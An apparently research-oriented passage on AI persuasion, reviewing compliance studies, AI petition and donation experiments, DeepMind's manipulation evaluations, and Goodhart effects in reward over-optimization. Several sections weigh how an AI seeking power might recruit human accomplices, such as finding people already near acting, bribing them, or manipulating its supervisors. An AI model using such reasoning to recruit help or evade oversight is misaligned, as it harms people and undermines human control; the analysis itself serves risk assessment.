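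Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to a small request changes how people see themselves. Someone who puts up a sign starts to think of themselves as a person who supports good causes, and acts accordingly.

The technique works, but much less well than this. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the existing experiments and found a correlation of only 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. That is roughly the difference between 42 and 58 percent of people agreeing. The technique also needed a request that would help others or the public. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original. When its researchers repeated the experiment in 2003, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland.

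The length of time between the requests made no difference in the pooled experiments, which favours a lasting change, since the effect of the small request had not faded by the time of the larger one. But if people were learning about themselves from their own behaviour, a more demanding first request should have had a larger effect, and Dillard and colleagues found no sign of that. Dolinski (2009) also reports evidence against the self-image explanation. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, thinks several processes are at work, including a wish to be consistent and commitment to the cause, but also irritation at being pushed, which makes people less likely to agree.

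People may also agree to a request without carrying it out. Freedman and Fraser recorded only whether people said yes to the large sign. In a related technique, the persuader first makes a request so large that people refuse it, then makes a smaller one. In pooled experiments, this made people somewhat more likely to agree to the smaller request, but had no clear effect on whether they did what they agreed to.

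Doing something good can even make it easier to do something bad later. In *Influences of past moral behavior*, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 people. Doing something good led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with helpful requests. In studies that measured bad behaviour, people who had first done something good behaved slightly worse, as if they had earned the right to. Someone whose first favour for an AI looked harmless and kind might therefore become a little more willing to do something wrong, without having adopted any new belief.

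Compliance alone doesn't reliably turn into belief. Saying something you don't believe can shift your attitude slightly for at least a few minutes, and doing one favour can make you more likely to agree to another. Neither line of research follows people from a single act of compliance to a conviction they still hold months later.

### Costly, secret and illegal acts

Researchers can't ethically persuade people to commit sabotage and count how many do it. Almost all the evidence above comes from studies of exercise, diet, road signs and student essays, so any conclusion about people helping an AI take power is an extrapolation.

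The gap between attitudes and actions is probably wider for serious crimes. A serious crime is risky and frightening, and often takes several steps, each of which gives the person a chance to stop. Wallace (1993), in *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency*, reviewed 240 studies and found that attitudes are better at predicting whether people approach or avoid something than whether they help or harm someone. An engineer's belief that AI systems deserve more freedom would therefore be a poor predictor of whether they would copy a model's files out of a data centre.

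Secrecy has mixed effects on whether people act on their attitudes. An accomplice who expects never to be found out has less to fear from other people's disapproval, which seems to have deterred many of the women in Linn's study. But a secret accomplice also has no friends who share the work and expect them to turn up.

An AI could pay someone to commit a crime without first convincing them that it was right, but dissonance theory gives no reason to expect that they would come to believe this afterward. A payment large enough to buy a crime also gives the accomplice a strong excuse for committing it, so they would have little need to decide that it was right. An AI that relied on bribes would probably have to keep paying.

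A simple model shows why small effects could still matter. Suppose willingness to do something follows a bell curve, and people act only if their willingness is above some threshold. Now suppose persuasion raises everyone's willingness by 0.36 standard deviations, the effect on behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found. For an easy act, the share of people who act would rise from 50 to 64 percent. For an extreme act with a threshold three standard deviations above average, it would rise from about 13 people in 10,000 to about 41.

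So the number of accomplices triples, although hardly anyone acts. A campaign that needs a majority would gain almost nothing from this, but an AI that needs one person might gain a lot. The model assumes that persuasion moves people as much towards a crime as towards more exercise, which is doubtful. It also leaves out the risk that one of the other 9,959 people reports the request. An AI would do much better to find the few people already close to acting, which is more a problem of mobilization than of persuasion.

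## Can AI get people to act, and do the same methods change minds?

In recent experiments, a seven-to-ten-minute chat with an AI got many people to sign a real petition or give away money they could have kept. But the messages that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures, so ratings alone may not show which messages get people to act. There is still too little evidence to show that changing minds and getting people to act are unrelated.

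### Signatures on real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. They randomly gave each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system, child poverty and the treatment of farmed pigs. One of several leading AI models then tried to persuade the person to sign, with instructions not to reveal this aim. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

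Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. To sign, those who said yes had to go to a petition page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

People who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The second experiment used different instructions and some different petitions, so the rise doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in the six months between them.

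The first experiment included three other acts:

| Act | Effect of the persuasive AI |
|---|---|
| Giving some of a bonus of 50p to £4 to the organisation | 4.9 points more of the bonus, or about 8p |
| Clicking the screen up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p a click | 2.3 more clicks |
| Leaving the money with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | 11.3 points more likely |

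The clicking result is fragile. It came partly from the child poverty petition, and without that petition it could be due to chance.

The AI seems to have changed what people did more than what they thought. In the second experiment, it raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations, but on the bell-curve model from the previous section, a 19.7-point rise in signing requires a shift in willingness of at least 0.5. In health experiments the pattern is usually the opposite. The difference is probably because many people already supported these causes and only needed a reason to act that day.

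### Were the most persuasive methods also the best at getting signatures?

The second experiment compared eight strategies. The AI could stir up empathy and outrage, help people make an if-then plan, describe them as people who act on their values, or lead them through a series of small commitments. It could also get them to imagine regretting not signing, give them facts about the issue, or give them facts about what one person's action achieves. The eighth strategy let the AI use any mix of these methods.

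All eight strategies increased signing. The mixed strategy increased it most, by 23.7 points, followed by if-then plans at 21.2 and small commitments at 20.6. Facts about the issue increased it least, by 16.2 points, even though they had the largest effect on attitudes.

The researchers then asked whether strategies that changed attitudes more also produced more signatures. The correlation was 0.18 across the eight strategies. It was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 conditions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of instruction.

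These correlations compare methods, and they show that knowing how much a method changed the average opinion was little help in predicting how many signatures it would collect. A person's opinion of a petition could still affect whether they sign it.

With so few methods to compare, even that conclusion is uncertain. A standard way to put a 95 percent interval around a correlation $r$ from $n$ points is to convert it to

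$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ and convert the results back. This gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The second interval includes everything from a fairly strong negative relation to a very strong positive one. Pooling the two experiments gives about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. That makes it unlikely that attitudes and signatures rise almost in step, but a moderate relation is still possible.

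Noise also pulls the correlation towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so chance would typically shift its signing rate by about two percentage points. The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy, and its test for differences between strategies implies that roughly two-thirds of the variation in signing was real. But while the strategies' effects on attitudes ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, their effects on signing differed by only 7.5 percentage points from worst to best, which left little variation in signing for attitudes to predict.

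The eight strategies may have had similar results because the AI was trying to get a signature in all of them. The request may have led people to sign more than the argument around it did. The control group also had the chance to sign, but without a seven-minute conversation leading up to it. A chatbot that asked people to sign without trying to persuade them would test this.

Comparing kinds of message gives better evidence than the correlations do. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but the two had about the same effect on signing (increases of 12 and 13 points). In the second, the facts strategy raised signing by 16 points, while the other seven strategies averaged 20. The researchers preregistered this analysis for the second experiment. Conditions where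 people said they had learned more also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but did not produce more signatures.

Facts about an issue changed minds but did not bring in more signatures than other methods. Information can still get people to act. The facts strategy increased signing by 16 points over the control group, and telling people what a signature achieves also gives them information.

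### Who signed?

Hackenburg and colleagues also split people by how much they had supported the petition before the conversation. The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not been strong supporters (what campaigners call persuasion) and increased signing mostly among those who had (mobilization).

This could explain why the two effects did not go together. Strong supporters also have little room to move up a seven-point scale, but the researchers checked this and concluded that it did not explain the pattern. They had not planned the split in advance, so it needs repeating.

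If the pattern holds, an AI can get people to act without changing their beliefs, even briefly. But an AI seeking help with a crime would find far fewer people who already sympathise than a campaign to protect trees would.

### Raising money against professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI against professional fundraisers in the donation experiment from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve in practice. Each of 2,888 people had a text conversation with the AI, a canvasser or a neutral chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

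| | Extra share of the £1 donated, compared with the neutral chat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3 points | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers | 6.6 points | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI's lead | 14.7 points | 11.3 to 18.1 |

One point is a penny per person, so compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised about 21p more per person and the canvassers about 7p more. The AI raised more than the canvassers partly because it persuaded more people to give something (by 6 percentage points) and partly because its donors gave about 13p more each.

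The AI clearly won this contest, but the conditions were unusual for the canvassers. Their company's donors had given an average of about £36 each, far more than anyone could give here. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, without the rapport of a conversation in person. The AI's threefold advantage in raising pennies over text might not hold for doorstep fundraising.

The experiment also can't show why the AI did better than the canvassers. People rated the AI higher on all seven methods the researchers asked about. The gap was largest for helping them plan when and how to act, even though the AI's instructions were only to give facts about what donations do. The researchers point out that people who feel convinced may rate everything about the conversation highly.

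The AI's effect here was much larger than the 4.9 points in the petition experiment. The two experiments used different charities and models, and the AI in the petition experiment asked for a signature, with the donation coming up only afterwards. A smaller effect on donations in that case fits the older finding that an attitude predicts an act best when it is about that act. The AI's effect on giving was no longer detectable a few months later.

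### Money, health and politics

Google DeepMind has tested whether its own model can manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating dangers, instead of appealing to evidence.

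Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. Some talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly favoured one side. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in another they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

Participants then had two chances to act on their final view, one of which cost money. They thought these were real, but the researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the charities, and stopped people from leaving the browser window to check. These are the shares who changed sides, among those who started on the other side, and the shares who agreed to each act:

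| | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave up some of a bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** changed preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Staked a bonus on their investments | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** changed preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
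| Asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Changes in belief sometimes came with changes in action, but not always. On policy, the AI changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign, but its effect on donations could be due to chance. In finance, it changed many minds and got more people to risk their bonus, but did not clearly get more people to ask for an adviser. In health, the manipulative AI changed more minds than the cards did but had no detectable effect on either action.

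The actions also differ in how closely they follow the AI's advice. Participants saw a petition that matched their final view, so some of the extra signatures may just reflect how many people the AI had won over. In finance, they staked the bonus on their own final mix of funds, so someone who had ignored the AI's recommendation could still have invested because the conversation made them more confident.

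These effects look smaller than those in the British petition experiments partly because they were measured against a more persuasive alternative. The comparison here was cards that already contained arguments for one side, whereas in the petition experiments it was a chat about recycling, which did nothing to promote the petition.

Results also differed greatly between countries. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit to action on policy and health, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. This is another sign that beliefs and actions can change separately, but it could also mean that people in some countries agree more readily to a researcher's request.

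### Did more manipulation work better?

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal.

The version of the AI told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version, but the two were about equally good at changing minds on policy and almost exactly equal at getting donations. The version told to manipulate did better on some measures in finance and health, though the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations.

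Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. None of the tactics was clearly related to action. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The model that identified the tactics was also unreliable on a set of harder examples, where it was right only 57 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent on clear ones.

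In AI tests, counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do, because a model could use few of these tactics and still be very persuasive.

### What does DeepMind's threshold cover?

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities, each with a threshold at which the company would consider extra precautions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to the point where severe harm could reasonably be expected. The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change considerably.

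The experiments measure only part of this. They cover both beliefs and behaviour, which is an improvement on most persuasion research. But the threshold combines the two, and the health results show that they don't always change together. The definition also doesn't give a figure for a "substantial" change.

Finance, health and politics are high-stakes subjects, but only small sums of money and imaginary pills were at stake in the experiments. This is hard to avoid because researchers can't ethically try to talk people out of their savings or medication. Inferring severe harm in the world from a small shift in an experiment therefore depends on expert judgement. Writing for DeepMind, King (2026) likewise warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

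Neither the threshold nor the tests require a change to last. The definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", and participants gave their final answers immediately after one conversation. That is reasonable for harms that a single act can cause, such as transferring savings to a fraudster. But the tests don't distinguish a model whose effects disappear in a week from one whose effects last for years, and that difference matters greatly for harms that depend on sustained support.

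The threshold is also about people misusing a model. DeepMind's framework addresses models that escape human control separately, mainly by testing whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight. The persuasion experiments are relevant to that danger, but they don't test whether a model could manipulate the engineers who supervise it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model reached neither the threshold for harmful manipulation nor the earlier warning level that would prompt a closer look. The model was more effective than the non-AI comparison, but not significantly more effective than previous models. Its similarity to previous models is reassuring only if they were not dangerously persuasive either. DeepMind also recommends less costly security for models that reach this threshold than for those that could automate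 AI research, partly because manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society could defend itself.

### How much can small acts in paid surveys show?

A signature or a donation is better evidence than a rating, because someone might choose 6 out of 7 to be polite but still refuse to give their email address. Random assignment also means that the persuasive conversation caused the extra signatures, rather than some difference between the groups. The British experiments therefore show that current AI can affect real choices, at least when the choice is easy and comes straight after the conversation.

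The size of the effect elsewhere is much less certain. The researchers paid people to read and answer the AI's messages. Most people who receive a political message from a stranger ignore it. If a share $q$ of the people an AI contacts are willing to talk, and talking raises signing by $\Delta$ points, the gain per 100 people contacted is

$$q \times \Delta$$

If, hypothetically, 2 percent of people are willing to talk to the AI and doing so raises their signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, the AI gains about 0.4 signatures for every 100 people it contacts. People who volunteer to talk may be easier or harder to persuade than others, but the calculation shows why getting attention could matter more than choosing the best strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

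Some participants may also have signed to please the chatbot or to keep a promise they had made to it a minute earlier, and the comparison with the control group cannot rule this out. This hardly matters to a campaign, which counts every signature equally, but it makes the signatures weaker evidence of belief.

It is also hard to tell how quickly the effect would shrink as acts required greater sacrifice. In the first petition experiment, people with bonuses of £2 to £4 gave about 12p more after talking to the persuasive AI, so the effect did not disappear when there was more money to lose. The clicking task, which required the most work, had the weakest result. But £4 and 100 clicks are trivial compared with losing a job or risking prison, so these experiments can't show at what point the AI's influence would run out.

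### Taking a chatbot's advice

People also act on what an AI tells them after the chat ends. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of the participants answered questions about what they had done.

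Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who had talked about hobbies and also received suggestions. The 16-point difference may have more to do with the subject than with the AI, since a person worried about their sleep has more reason to try a suggestion than a person who has just been told about a new board game.

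The researchers did not observe whether anyone followed the advice. Participants may have misremembered, or said they followed it because that sounded better. Some would have done the same anyway, since people often ask for advice about changes they already want to make. A group that thought about the same problems without a chatbot would have helped separate these cases.

The trial's best evidence of the AI's own influence comes from a smaller comparison, in which Luettgau and colleagues randomly gave some versions of the chatbot personal details about the participant, such as age and answers to earlier questions. This raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. The effect is small and only just distinguishable from zero, but it could be larger for an ordinary chatbot, which may have months of conversations to draw on.

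People did not seem much more cautious when the advice was more serious. More than 60 percent reported following advice that an AI grader had rated as high-stakes because it was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. This makes the earlier scenario of officials relying on an AI adviser somewhat more plausible, although few participants were making decisions that affected anyone outside their families and workplaces.

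Following the advice brought no more lasting benefit than an ordinary chat. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but this difference was gone by the follow-up. Participants who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but this was equally true when the advice was about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better for other reasons.

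In this trial, people who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report weeks later that they had done so. But this correlation compares people, some of whom are keener than others, so a developer can't tell from it whether the chatbot that produces the strongest intentions on the day would also produce the most action.

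## What happens when a persuader is selected on the immediate response?

Choosing messages by the immediate response usually favors ones that also have some lasting effect, but that effect is much smaller than the scores suggest. This selection reduces lasting persuasion only if the messages with the best immediate scores tend to be worse than others at producing it.

### Splitting the response into two parts

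Let $I$ be a message's immediate effect, in points on a rating scale. It has two parts:

$$I = B + C$$

$B$ is the part that is still there months later. $C$ is the part that fades, such as the effect of politeness, the freshness of an argument or the pressure of the moment. Both vary by message. A good joke, for example, might have a large $C$ and almost no $B$.

Suppose a persuader drafts $n$ messages and sends the one with the highest $I$. If $B$ and $C$ follow a joint bell curve, a message's expected $B$ rises in a straight line with its $I$:

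$$E[B \mid I] = \mu_B + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(B,I)}{\mathrm{Var}(I)}\,(I-\mu_I)$$

Here $\mu_B$ and $\mu_I$ are averages over all drafts. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(B,I)$, measures how much $B$ and $I$ rise and fall together, and $\mathrm{Var}(I)$ is the square of the standard deviation, $\mathrm{SD}(I)$.

On average, the best of $n$ drafts has an $I$ that is $m_n \times \mathrm{SD}(I)$ above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Putting this into the equation gives

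$$\text{expected gain in } B = m_n \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(B,I)}{\mathrm{SD}(I)}$$

The chatbot with a reward model in the earlier political experiment drafted at least 12 replies per turn, so this example uses $n = 12$, which gives $m_n$ of about 1.63. Suppose the passing part varies twice as much between messages as the lasting part, with $\mathrm{SD}(B) = 1$ and $\mathrm{SD}(C) = 2$. If the two parts are independent, $\mathrm{Var}(I) = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(B,I) = 1$. The chosen message has an immediate effect 3.64 points above average, but a lasting effect only 0.73 points above average. A persuader who could see $B$ directly would have chosen a message with a lasting effect 1.63 points above average.

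If $B$ and $C$ have a correlation of $\rho$, then $\mathrm{Cov}(B,I) = 1 + 2\rho$ and $\mathrm{Var}(I) = 5 + 4\rho$:

| Correlation between $B$ and $C$ | Gain in immediate effect | Gain in lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 4.31 | 1.23 |
| 0 | 3.64 | 0.73 |
| −0.3 | 3.18 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 2.82 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 2.19 | −0.73 |

So noise alone weakens the gain but doesn't reverse it. $B$ falls only if messages with a larger passing effect tend to have a smaller lasting one, with a correlation below $-\mathrm{SD}(B)/\mathrm{SD}(C)$, which is −0.5 here. If the lasting effect varied more than the passing effect, no correlation would be negative enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse the same set-up but assume that the goal (here, the lasting effect) varies more than the error (the passing effect), so the goal always rises in their result.

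The gain from selection grows slowly as drafts are added, because $m_n$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026). With independent parts, the gain in $B$ is 1.45 points for a thousand drafts and about 2.2 for a million, which is only three times the gain from 12 drafts.

A real chatbot also has to predict $I$ before it sends a message, and its prediction errors act as another passing part. If those errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the gain in $B$ from 12 drafts falls from 0.73 to 0.44. Better models of people would reduce the errors, but even perfect prediction of $I$ would only bring the gain back to 0.73, because the remaining loss comes from choosing drafts by $I$ instead of $B$.

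Fading creates a Goodhart problem only if some messages keep a larger share of their effect than others. If every message kept exactly 14 percent, the message with the best immediate score would also have the best lasting effect, and the search would select it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. A demand effect that added five points to every message would be equally harmless to the search. Average retention figures from follow-up studies therefore can't show whether the search is choosing the right messages.

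### Four ways a score can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four forms of the problem. One of them, regressional Goodhart, is the independent case above. Anyone who selects on an imperfect score also selects for its errors, so the winner's true quality tends to be lower than its score. If a campaign tests 12 leaflets and prints the one with the best ratings, those ratings are probably due in part to luck or a joke that people will soon forget. The leaflet is still probably better than one chosen at random. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable.

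In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. For example, chatbots that give people six facts may change minds for longer than those that give two. A search based on this pattern might produce a chatbot that gives eighty facts in ten minutes, at which point people stop checking them and agree because they are tired. The pattern held in the conversations where it was found, but these conversations are of a different kind.

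Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a score without changing what normally produces it. People who sign a petition usually support it, so signatures are reasonable evidence of support. If the organisers enter everyone who signs into a prize draw, they will get more signatures without much more support. Likewise, people who type "you've convinced me" may be more likely than others to stay convinced, but a chatbot doesn't make people more likely to stay convinced by coaxing them into typing it.

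Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. If a campaign pays a firm for each signature, the firm has a reason to invent names. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The person being persuaded can also play this role. Someone who notices that a chatbot stops arguing once they agree may agree just to end the argument.

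The search is certain to produce some gain only under the regressional form. Under the other forms, messages with a large $C$ and a small $B$ can rank highest, and a larger search is more likely to find them.

### When a few messages spoil the search

The bell curve is an important assumption because some quantities have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common. Wealth is an example, since one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a town combined, whereas nobody is a thousand times taller than their neighbours.

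Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. They prove that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, accepting only extremely high scores gives no more true value, on average, than accepting any score. If the error has a light tail, as a bell curve does, and true value has no upper limit, stronger selection keeps increasing the average true value, because an extreme score usually requires both a large error and a high true value. When the error has a heavy tail, an extreme score is more likely to come from one very large error, which is unrelated to the true value.

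Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find that when errors follow a Laplace distribution, the true value rises as selection gets stronger, then levels off above average. This distribution has a heavier tail than a bell curve, but not one heavy enough to make selection useless.

A rating can't go above 100, so its errors can't strictly have heavy tails. That doesn't remove the problem, because a small number of misleading messages can still take over the top of the scale. Suppose one draft in a thousand is a trick, such as a false claim that a child will die unless the person agrees immediately. It always gets the highest rating but has only an average lasting effect. The other drafts follow the worked example, with independent parts. The expected gain in $B$ is then the ordinary gain multiplied by the chance that no draft is a trick:

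$$0.999^{\,n} \times 0.447\,m_n$$

| Drafts | Gain in $B$ without tricks | Gain in $B$ with tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.00 |

The search does best with about 150 drafts, and by 10,000 it is no better than sending a random message. Someone who tested it with 12 drafts would almost certainly miss this decline. Gui and colleagues prove that, in general, a fault in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores hardly matters until the number of drafts is around $1/\delta$.

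*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The tricks in the table are an example of the weak form. If people later realised that they had been tricked and turned against the cause, that would be the strong form.

Even when the effects of messages follow bell curves, a reversal can occur if some kinds of message vary more in their effects than others. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show this for right and wrong answers to a problem in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, and the same reasoning applies equally well to persuasion. Suppose factual messages have an average immediate effect of 10 points with a standard deviation of 3. Messages that pressure people average 6 points, but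 their standard deviation is 5 because pressure sometimes works very well and sometimes offends. Suppose also that only the factual messages have lasting effects.

With six drafts of each kind, the best factual message will score about 13.8 and the best pressuring one about 12.3, so the search will usually choose facts. With 500 of each, the expected best scores are 19.1 and 21.2, and it will usually choose pressure. The lead changes hands at about 27 drafts of each kind. Yano and colleagues give a formula for the point at which this happens,

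$$n^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. For these messages the formula gives only about 7 drafts, because it approximates $m_n$ by $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is too high when $n$ is small. The formula is still useful for seeing what matters. A small number of drafts favours the kind of message with the higher average, and a large number favours the kind with the wider spread.

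### What experiments on over-optimization show

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores. They used both selection, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well.

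The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond $d = \alpha/\beta$ the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers and then found that it held for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data generally delayed or reduced the fall.

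They also showed that independent bell-curve noise could not have made the gold score fall, which agrees with the worked example. They attributed the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the search found answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer answers tend to be better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that more capable models might not follow the same curves.

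Later work has found similar declines in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to mark each answer against a checklist. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. Leaving out a random part of the checklist at each step made the decline smaller, probably because the model could no longer rely on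 the same shortcuts.

A better judge reduces only the mistakes made in applying a score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on checklist scores from a weak or a strong AI judge. On an outside test of medical answers, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge improved until the end. But when other AI judges compared answers without the checklist, they preferred answers from before this training even to those of a model trained with a strong judge. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the checklist mostly rewarded completeness. A persuader selected on the immediate response would have the same problem even if it predicted that response very well, because its score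 leaves out lasting change.

But a rise followed by a fall is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, choosing from up to 32 answers. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all involving writing computer code, so selection still worked in most cases, at least with that many answers. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that the scores of two reward models looked light-tailed, though they note that real errors are probably not independent of true value.

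The gain from search is also limited by the amount of data used to train the reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only 40 percent. By the same logic, a persuader can't make up for a shortage of human reactions by drafting more messages.

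All these experiments used judgements of answers, and most of the "true" scores came from another AI. The experiments show that over-optimization is a real danger when a search is strong, but they don't show how strong a search would have to be for over-optimization to begin in persuasion.

### Flattery that fades, or lasting change as a by-product?

A search on immediate responses is likely to find mostly flattery and pressure, because they are easy to produce and work on almost anyone, whereas a good argument depends on the subject and on what the person already knows. Flattery and pressure may also reduce lasting persuasion. A chatbot that spends ten minutes praising someone has less time to give reasons, and a person who agrees under pressure has less need to think about them. $B$ and $C$ would then be negatively correlated. In Kelman's essay experiment, for example, more pressure produced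 more conformity but less attitude change.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a more general case for pessimism in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that any formal objective leaves out some of what its designers want, that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for powerful AI, and that nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins. Their argument is strongest for goals that nobody can write down, such as satisfying human preferences in general. Lasting persuasion is a much simpler goal, because researchers can check whether an opinion lasted by asking the same people again in three months. They can therefore measure the point at which search stops working, though finding it takes time.

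The opposite view is that immediate and lasting persuasion share causes. A clear argument that answers someone's actual objection will probably persuade them more, both immediately and in the long term. Attention and trust could also help with both. If they do share causes, optimizing for the immediate response would produce lasting change as a by-product.

The follow-up studies described earlier allow a rough check. When two methods differ in their immediate effect, we can measure what fraction of the difference remains later. This fraction corresponds to the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(B,I)/\mathrm{Var}(I)$, which is 0.2 in the worked example with independent parts.

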